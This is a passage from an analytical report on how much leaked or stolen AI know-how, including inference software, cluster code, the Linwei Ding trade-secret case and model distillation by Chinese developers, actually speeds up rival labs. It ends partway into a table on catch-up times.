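Material of this kind has reached outsiders at least once and perhaps twice. Mercor supplies training data written by specialists it recruits. In a notice to people whose personal data was involved, it confirmed that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. According to The Next Web, the exposed information may have included AI companies' data-selection criteria, labelling instructions and training strategies. Several companies began investigating what they had lost.

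Those companies evidently took the possibility seriously, but that doesn't show that a rival benefited. None of these accounts identifies the training methods the files described or a developer that used them. Labelling instructions could save a rival many rounds of revising its own, while a batch of finished answers might duplicate what the rival could buy from the same specialists.

More is known about what leaked from Anthropic. At the end of March the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the code had more than 512,000 lines and that people had copied it more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) adds that the leak revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance, and that it was the second leak of the tool's code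 in just over a year. The code was for the scaffold, so anyone who copied it still needed a model to run inside it.

International Business Times UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) describes a race to replicate the tool. This is evidence that people used the code, but none of these reports measures whether a competing agent improved. A competitor could test this by running its own model on the same programming tasks in its old scaffold and in one rebuilt with ideas from the leak.

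Axios considers the list of unreleased features a gift to competitors. They could start work on the same features early, but they would have seen each one anyway when Anthropic released it. If a feature's idea is obvious from the finished product, the leak could save them at most the time between the leak and the release.

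## Inference and infrastructure engineering

Efficient inference lowers the cost of serving customers. It also speeds up development, because a developer runs its existing models constantly while it builds the next one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times. Models also write synthetic data one token at a time, and research agents may run for hours on a single job.

Generating a trillion tokens of synthetic text would have cost between $280,000 and $30 million in April 2026, depending on the model. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for its smaller V4 model and $3.48 for the larger one, while Anthropic charged $25 and OpenAI $30. For a developer that runs its own model, the cost depends partly on its serving software.

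### How much faster training can get

Suppose that writing the attempts, which researchers call sampling, takes a share $f$ of the compute in a reinforcement-learning run. If a better program makes sampling $s$ times as fast, the whole run speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If sampling takes 70% of the compute and becomes twice as fast, the run speeds up by a factor of $1/(0.3 + 0.35)$, or about 1.54. A run that took 100 days would take 65, provided the developer can move chips freely between sampling and training.

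| Share of compute used for sampling | Speed-up if sampling is twice as fast | Speed-up if sampling is ten times as fast | Limit if sampling is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The effect on the whole model is smaller, because reinforcement learning is only part of its training. The first reinforcement-learning phase of DeepSeek-R1 took about 15% of total training compute. Making that phase 1.54 times as fast would cut the total by about 5%, which is equivalent to about a week of progress for a developer whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If reinforcement learning took half the compute, the same improvement would be equivalent to nearly four weeks.

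### Where the savings come from

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose the weights fill 70 GB and the chip can read 3.5 TB a second. It can read the weights 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second while most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle. Much of inference engineering is finding ways to read less data or produce more tokens from each read.

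The most basic way to save computation is to cache attention results. A transformer uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. These don't change, so the serving program computes them once and stores them. Without this cache, the model would have to process 1 token, then 2, and so on up to 1,000 to write a 1,000-token answer. That adds up to about 500,000 token computations instead of 1,000.

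But the cache takes up a lot of memory. A model with 80 layers might store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. Each token needs about 0.33 MB, so a 100,000-token session needs about 33 GB. A simple serving program reserves enough space for the longest answer allowed. If the limit is 2,000 tokens and the average answer has 500, three-quarters of the reserved space goes unused. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give PagedAttention, from the serving program vLLM, as an example of a better approach. It divides the memory into small pages and assigns them as an answer grows, so in this example the same memory could hold almost four times as many requests.

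A chip that holds more requests can run larger batches. With 64 requests in a batch, it reads the weights once to produce 64 tokens, so larger batches increase output until arithmetic or the caches become the bottleneck. The simplest program waits for every request in a batch to finish before starting another batch. If seven requests need 100 tokens each and an eighth needs 1,000, only 21% of the batch's capacity is used. Continuous batching fills each place with a new request as soon as it opens, which could increase output more than fourfold in this example. It suits reinforcement learning because attempts at hard problems vary greatly in length. Near the end of a round, though, the program may run out of new requests, leaving some capacity idle until the last few long attempts finish.

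Low-precision arithmetic makes the weights smaller. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the weight data read from memory and can nearly double the speed of generation, but the rounding introduces errors. In reinforcement learning, the rounded copy of the model that generates the attempts may assign slightly different probabilities from the copy being trained, and this mismatch can make training unstable.

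Specialised kernels save time on individual operations. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. FlashAttention is a well-known kernel for comparing every token in a passage with every other. For a passage of 32,000 tokens, each comparison produces a table of about a billion numbers, or 2 GB at two bytes each, and a model makes many such comparisons in every layer. An ordinary program writes each table to the chip's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks, keeping running totals in the chip's fastest memory, and never writes out the whole table.

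The largest models don't fit on one chip. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion weights fills 1.6 TB, more than 11 times the memory of a chip with 140 GB. Engineers can divide each layer among several chips, put different layers on different chips, or place the parts of a mixture-of-experts model on separate chips. All of these arrangements make chips wait for one another. If $p$ groups of chips each hold some of the layers and work through $m$ small batches in turn, the idle share of their time is roughly

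$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With eight groups and eight batches, the chips are idle 47% of the time. With 64 batches, they are idle 10% of the time and finish the same work about 1.7 times as fast. More batches may need more memory, so the best number depends on the model and the chips.

Some of these savings overlap. A large batch already spreads each read of the weights across many tokens, so shrinking the weights helps less. These methods are also public, and anyone can download free serving software such as vLLM. A stolen serving system would help a rival only to the extent that it runs the rival's models on the rival's chips faster than free software does.

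### Keeping a large run alive

Cluster software assigns work to thousands of chips, detects faults and restarts training after a failure. It regularly saves the weights and the rest of the training state so that a failure destroys only the work done since the last save.

Good cluster software becomes more valuable as the number of chips grows. If each chip fails on average once every five years and any failure stops the whole run, a run on 1,000 chips will stop about every 44 hours, and a run on 16,000 chips about every 2.7 hours. The table compares two programs, ignoring the time spent saving progress.

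| Chips | Useful time if the program saves hourly and takes 30 minutes to restart | Useful time if it saves every 6 minutes and takes 3 minutes to restart | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 99.8% | 2% |
| 16,000 | 70% | 96% | 38% |

On 16,000 chips, a run that needs 90 days of useful work would take about 128 days with the slower program and 93 with the faster one. A rival at that scale with nothing comparable could save five weeks by stealing the faster program. A rival with 1,000 chips would save about two days.

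A developer that ranks its secrets only by compute-equivalent gain could overlook its cluster software, because software that reduces interruptions doesn't reduce the number of operations in the finished training run.

### How quickly inference gets cheaper

No public study isolates the value of a leading company's serving software, but some estimate how quickly inference as a whole gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), a mock version of AIME (a mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks). The study took token prices for April 2024 to October 2025 from archived copies of a price-comparison site and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but use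 so many tokens that each answer is expensive.

They then fitted this equation for each test:

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right) + \beta_2 t$$

Here $y$ is the model's score as a fraction, $t$ is the date, and the coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how quickly the price changes for a fixed score. In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Among the remaining models, which were the best available deals, the price for a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year.

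To estimate how much of this came from better methods, they looked only at open-weight models. Any company can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which reduces costs by about 30% a year. They attribute the rest, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

| Test | Yearly fall, frontier models | Yearly fall, open frontier models | Open frontier models, hardware effect removed | All open models, hardware effect removed |
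|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 0.85× (0.4–1.7) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) | 1.9× (1.0–3.6) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

The brackets give 90% confidence intervals, and a figure below 1 means the price rose. The threefold estimate depends heavily on looking only at the frontier. Across all open models, the science test shows no clear fall in price once the hardware effect is removed. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers optimise for other things, such as speed or skills that these tests don't cover. The programming data is too sparse to rule out zero progress.

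The rate also varied with the models' ability. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Serving software can account for only part of the threefold fall, because better training and distillation also produce small models that match last year's large ones and cost less to run. As a rough guide, the cost of inference halves in about seven and a half months at that rate, so a rival that stole a way to halve its own cost would gain about that much progress in inference efficiency. This would speed up its next model only to the extent that inference was slowing development.

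### What DeepSeek's figures reveal

DeepSeek has strong engineers, but Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that it "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei, which makes chips, has no frontier developer to show that they work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarce compute probably encouraged many of the efficiency methods that Chinese developers have published.

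On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the inference code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, together with figures from its live service. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main numbers for the Ascend 950DT:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average length of input | 98,440 tokens |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one request | 137.9 tokens a second |
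| Input processed per card, without help from the cache | 26,030 tokens a second |
| Input processed per card, counting cached tokens | 929,600 tokens a second |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |

The two figures for input processing differ by a factor of about 36, entirely because of the cache. With 97.2% of the input cached, the card processes only the remaining 2.8%, and 26,030 divided by 0.028 is about 929,600. An average request would take 3.8 seconds of one card's time without the cache and about 0.1 seconds with it.

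Such a high rate of reuse depends on how customers use the model as well as on engineering. An agent typically resends its whole history at every step, so most of its input repeats earlier requests. But engineers still have to decide what to keep, where to store it and which machine should receive the next request. At a 90% hit rate, each card would handle about 260,000 input tokens a second, less than a third of DeepSeek's figure. Reinforcement learning for agents repeats input in the same way, so a good cache would speed up sampling too, although it wouldn't make the model write its output faster.

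Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that these figures come from a two-hour snapshot. They don't include a comparison with the same model running on another program, so we can't tell from them how much of the performance comes from DeepSeek's code.

The value of a software improvement depends partly on how many chips it runs on. In September, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of these cards at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If better software made each card 10% more productive, DeepSeek would gain the equivalent of 16,000 extra cards without waiting for Huawei to make them. The same software would also save money for a company that could buy more chips, but it would save that company less time.

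DeepSeek planned to use the cards for inference, not training. They could still speed it up if using them to serve customers freed DeepSeek's other chips for training.

### How far the know-how transfers between chips

Serving software depends on the hardware to varying degrees. A rule for deciding which cached text to delete could work on almost any hardware, but a kernel has to match a chip's memory sizes, arithmetic units and instructions. Code that moves data between chips has to match the network.

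DeepSeek, for example, already had public libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips, but had to add support for Huawei's Ascend chips to each. Shan and Patel describe the release of that support, on 30 September 2026, as the product of an exchange in which Huawei contributed the hardware and its basic software, and DeepSeek contributed engineering and demanding models to run.

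A chipmaker's basic software also ties code to its chips. Nvidia's chips run programs written for its CUDA system, and the South China Morning Post describes Huawei's CANN as the equivalent. A rival that stole CUDA kernels but used Huawei's Ascend chips would have to rewrite them. Doing so can improve performance substantially. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quotes an estimate that Huawei's older 910C chip reached 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, and more with hand-written kernels.

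Some tools reduce this dependence. DeepSeek's release included Ascend support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels. A programmer describes the calculation in fairly general terms, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a particular chip. The programmer may still need to adjust block sizes and memory use for a different chip, but doesn't have to rewrite the kernel from scratch.

AI agents could also do some of the rewriting, but this seems to be one of their weaker areas for now. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing inference and serving code. A working example for the chip a rival uses would still save it scarce engineering effort.

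According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek has released the inference code it uses in production. Anyone can download this version, so stealing it would be pointless. A developer with Ascend chips can now start from it, while one with Nvidia chips can use only its more general ideas. Later improvements that DeepSeek keeps private could still be worth stealing, but only while they remain better than the public version.

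### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI infrastructure secrets involves Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that he worked on software that helped graphics processors (GPUs) run machine-learning jobs efficiently in Google's data centres. It accuses him of taking more than 1,000 confidential files while secretly working with two Chinese companies, Rongshu and his own startup Zhisuan.

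The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. All seven concern systems for training and running models, not the models themselves:

| Material | Categories in the indictment | What a recipient would need to use it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the machines that hold them | 1 and 2 | TPUs, or a factory able to make similar chips |
| Software that manages TPUs and assigns work to them | 3 | TPUs |
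| Google's GPU machines and the software that connects and manages them | 4 and 5 | Large numbers of GPUs |
| A custom network card and its software | 6 and 7 | The card, or the means to make one |

The GPU material would probably have been easiest for a startup to use, because Google bought those chips from another company. The TPU documents could still have taught an engineer how to coordinate thousands of chips, but the startup would have had to adapt the designs to different hardware.

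Zhisuan proposed to build cluster-management software, the subject of much of the material Ding had taken. In November 2023 he sent a company chat group a document that mentioned Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The startup programme MiraclePlus had accepted the company, and an affiliate of the programme received a 7% stake in return for investment.

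In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the material at more than 2,000 pages. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence of this insufficient and acquitted him on those counts, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

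On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

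There is little evidence that the theft helped anyone build anything. The indictment describes plans, presentations and a search for investors, but no working system. Ding's lawyer said in closing arguments that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer has an obvious reason to argue this. The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but that verdict doesn't establish that a competitor benefited.

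The American government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities in October. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in, support or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. The sanctions therefore do not show that the theft gave anyone technical help. Zhisuan may have gained only credibility with investors from Ding's claim that he could copy and modify Google's technology.

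### Large codebases and short ideas

A thief who takes a codebase gets a system that already works, including fixes for problems that a brief description would leave out. To run it, the thief needs compatible chips and supporting software, and people who can work out what the code does. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to write a library of kernels for its own chips. Adapting a stolen library written for the same chips might take 2 months and save 10. Adapting one written for another company's chips might take 8 months and save 4. If an equally good public library came out after 3 months, neither theft could save more than 3 months.

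A short idea is easier to transfer between chips and between generations of models, but the rival has to write and test its own implementation, which is harder for some ideas than others. Continuous batching can be described in one sentence, but a serving program that uses it well has to manage memory, sudden increases in demand and failures. Changing the number of small batches in a split model may take one line in a settings file, and in the earlier example it made the chips 1.7 times as productive.

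Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that small insights are harder to protect because one person can memorise them, while a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal. But more employees usually need access to infrastructure code, which creates more opportunities for a leak. The researchers see no strong relationship between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

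Infrastructure code also becomes outdated when the hardware or the model changes. A new chip may need different kernels, and a new attention design may store different information in its cache. A rival that copied the code once would have to maintain it alone and would miss the owner's later corrections.

If OpenAI used its roughly $50 billion of compute for 2026 just 5% more efficiently, it would gain the equivalent of about $2.5 billion more. But at 15-fold annual growth, its next model would arrive only about a week sooner. A skilled developer with few chips and immature software could save more time, but only if the stolen code suited its hardware.

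Design documents may be the most useful form of infrastructure know-how for a rival with different chips. They are much shorter than the code and can explain how the owner coordinates machines, handles failures and avoids bottlenecks. The rival's engineers could then write their own version. The material in the Ding indictment consists largely of such specifications and design documents, so a company that locks down its source code should restrict access to its design documents too.

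## What a rival can learn without theft

A theft saves a rival at most the time the rival would need to get the same knowledge another way. For many AI secrets that time is short. Companies publish papers and release models, researchers change employers, and each new product shows competitors what is possible. Some developers also train their models on the outputs of a competitor's model, often against the competitor's terms of use.

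### Papers, open models, hiring and announcements

Published research gives a developer an idea and some evidence that it works. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model released in July 2026, uses two design changes that the company had recently published, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. One reduces the memory and computation that attention needs for long inputs, and the other lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. Moonshot says these changes, together with a sparser mixture-of-experts design and better training and data recipes, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. A gain of that size would save about four months for a developer whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Competitors could copy the two published changes, but Moonshot hadn't disclosed its training data or methods when it announced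 the model.

Open models let competitors skip more of the work. Cursor built its coding models on the weights of Kimi K2.5, and the American company Thinking Machines used the same model to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

Hiring spreads unpublished knowledge. The law generally lets people use their skills in a new job but not their old employer's secrets, and in practice the two are hard to separate. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions between companies with a lot of compute and companies with little, so hiring doesn't consistently favour the followers. Pay may favour the leaders, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, around twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for purchasing power.

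Even an announcement without technical details can help competitors, because they learn from it that a goal is reachable and worth funding. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners broke that barrier soon after Roger Bannister did. One example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

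A rival that knows how to build a model still needs time to train it. Epoch AI gives the example of a follower that fully understands a new model on the day it comes out but needs three months to train its own. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, it roughly doubles in those three months. A rival that steals the recipe on release day faces the same delay, so it would have to steal the recipe earlier to catch up by release.

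### What distillation transfers

A company that distils a competitor's model through its public interface usually gets only text, whereas someone with the weights can record the probability of every possible token. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, therefore prefers to call the practice "synthetic data generation". He thinks most distillation is fairly benign and consists of using a strong model to clean up and improve existing data.

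The table shows how much a model can learn from another model's outputs. It compares the scores of R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, with those of four smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that learned from R1's outputs. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests science.

| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
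| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA, where guessing alone would give about 25%. Distillation can teach a small model how to work through familiar problems, but the small model can't hold all of a large model's knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that the students needed several times less pretraining compute than other models to reach a given score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens.

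Savings across many skills are probably smaller. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound. Another clue is that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a developer's compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

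Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Suppose a teacher writes an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens. To use it in reinforcement learning as if the student had written it, a developer would have to give it the weight

$$w(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_S(y_i)}{p_T(y_i)}$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave to each token. If the student's probabilities are typically 99% of the teacher's, a 1,000-token answer gets a weight of about 0.00004 and has almost no effect on training. So the student has to write its own attempts, and Lambert notes that writing them takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

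Beren Millidge, who argued that better data explains much of AI's progress, thinks this makes distillation far less important than many people assume. In his view, distillation mostly supplies starting data, which teaches a model enough for reinforcement learning to begin. This can help with problems the model would otherwise never solve. But DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples of reasoning to start from. That version worked, though it was less efficient and behaved slightly oddly. Millidge considers starting data easier to get than varied exercises and reliable grading, which a developer has to build itself.

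Millidge also compares distillation to paying experts to write out solutions, as American companies do. Chinese companies could hire their own experts, but copying a model is much cheaper. If he is right, losing access to American models would raise their costs more than it would slow them down.

Using a teacher's answers well also takes skill. Lambert warns that data from a strong teacher sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers struggle to predict. A student can also overtake its teacher. His example is a Claude Sonnet model that was better than Anthropic's larger Opus model for a time, partly because the company had distilled Opus into it so well.

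### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
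| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

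Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. He estimates that the other two companies could have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That is enough to improve post-training meaningfully, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens. By the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion to 4 billion tokens. The top of that range is about the amount needed to distil R1, but that amount transformed small models that couldn't yet reason well, and DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model.

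In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made broader accusations in a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also wrote that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

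The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights the agencies' point that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of distilled data. Adding the price of the data would probably raise that figure only slightly, since even 10 billion output tokens would cost $250,000 at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged in April 2026. The figure also omits the larger amount that DeepSeek would have had to spend on data of that quality if nobody else had built a model that could write it.

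None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. But in July, when White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public only about two weeks before K3 launched (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Two weeks is far too short to pretrain such a large model, but it might be long enough to add some of Fable's answers late in post-training, which took the K2-Horizon team about 13 days. Xian's argument also doesn't apply to older American models.

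The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In July, its Ministry of Commerce called them baseless and added that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that, after the advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

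OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling them on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

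The legal status of distillation is unclear. Toner says in her Senate testimony that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI treat distillation by competitors as a breach of contract, while researchers who don't build competing products can usually distil models without objection. She adds that distillation might count as improper acquisition of trade secrets if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

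### How much difference does it make?

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the companies benefited, because distillation is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost $2.5 million, less than 2% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. Mowshowitz says in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little. He thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3 but was nowhere near the whole explanation.

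Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, and accepts that this lets them speed up or skip some stages of development. But she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and that several other factors, some lawful and some not, matter at least as much. She warns against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese progress rests only on theft. Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", because they can be massive for a skill that a developer hasn't yet learned to train and small where it already has a good method. He doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on how far they lag.

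These judgements are compatible with the agencies' evidence. Distillation could be central to a company's strategy because it is cheap and easy to scale, yet explain only part of the company's progress. The agencies' wording is hard to reconcile with Toner's only if "core" means that the companies couldn't have come close without distillation.

Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving seems to imply a larger effect, but it is relative to having no teacher at all. By that measure, if distillation gave a developer short of chips a threefold gain, it would save about seven months, as much as the average Chinese lag. A company that lost access to Claude could still distil an open model, as Thinking Machines did, or an older model of its own. The disputed practice, distilling the best closed model, therefore saves only what it adds over distilling one of those.

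An American company could measure that difference by training one copy of an open model on answers from its own best model and another on answers from the best open model, then giving both copies the same reinforcement learning. If the two copies finished with similar scores, answers from the company's model would be of little use to a rival.

The benefit of distillation could also disappear. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that companies relying on distillation were building on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Developers can prevent rivals from distilling their best models by keeping them private, because distillation requires querying the model.

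### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind the frontier using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it finds the best open model and works out how long ago the frontier was at that level. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on its release day. The lag then grew by a day each day until a better open model appeared.

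From January to late May 2026, open models were four months behind closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. This estimate is lenient, because it counts an open model as level unless the older closed model was significantly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the average rises to six months.

Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14, and the longest was the time it took a Chinese model to overtake GPT-4. Although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, this average can't be compared directly with the four-month lag for open models to show rapid catching up, because the two figures cover different periods and use different rules for deciding when one model has matched another. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open models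 was three months, so on that measure the gap had widened slightly.

Other assessments also put the Chinese models behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model was China's best in November 2025 but lagged behind leading American models. Moonshot itself acknowledged that Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to CyberScoop.

A rival may lag much less in one skill than it does on average. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry reports. A company estimating how long a secret will last should therefore look at the rival's lag in the skill that the secret improves.

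### How fast the cost of catching up falls

A follower with less compute can match an older frontier model once methods have improved enough. For MIRI's estimate of how fast this happens, Aaron Scher grouped models by their scores on an index of ten tests. He then measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute any model had needed to reach each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels was nearly 60-fold.

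As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and did better on the tests.

One critic objected that the method was unreliable because the rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. He also suspected that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had distorted the result, because they used an unusually large amount of compute to reach their scores and so made later models seem very efficient. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew that part of his objection.

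Scher's measure has other problems. Newer developers may train specifically for the tests or include leaked questions in their data. The measure doesn't count most post-training compute or the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. It also leaves out many of the leading closed models, because nobody outside their companies knows how much compute they took. Scher's best guess, after considering other research, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. The critic agreed that the older estimate of threefold was too low for developers that are catching up.

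The rate matters because it determines how long a shortage of compute holds a follower back. If a rival has $1/n$ of the compute that the leader used, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of $c$ each year while its own supply grows by a factor of $s$, it catches up with the leader's old model after

$$12 \times \frac{\ln n}{\ln (c \times s)}$$

months. The table applies this to a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute.

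| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months to match, if the rival's compute stays the same | Months to match, if it doubles each year |
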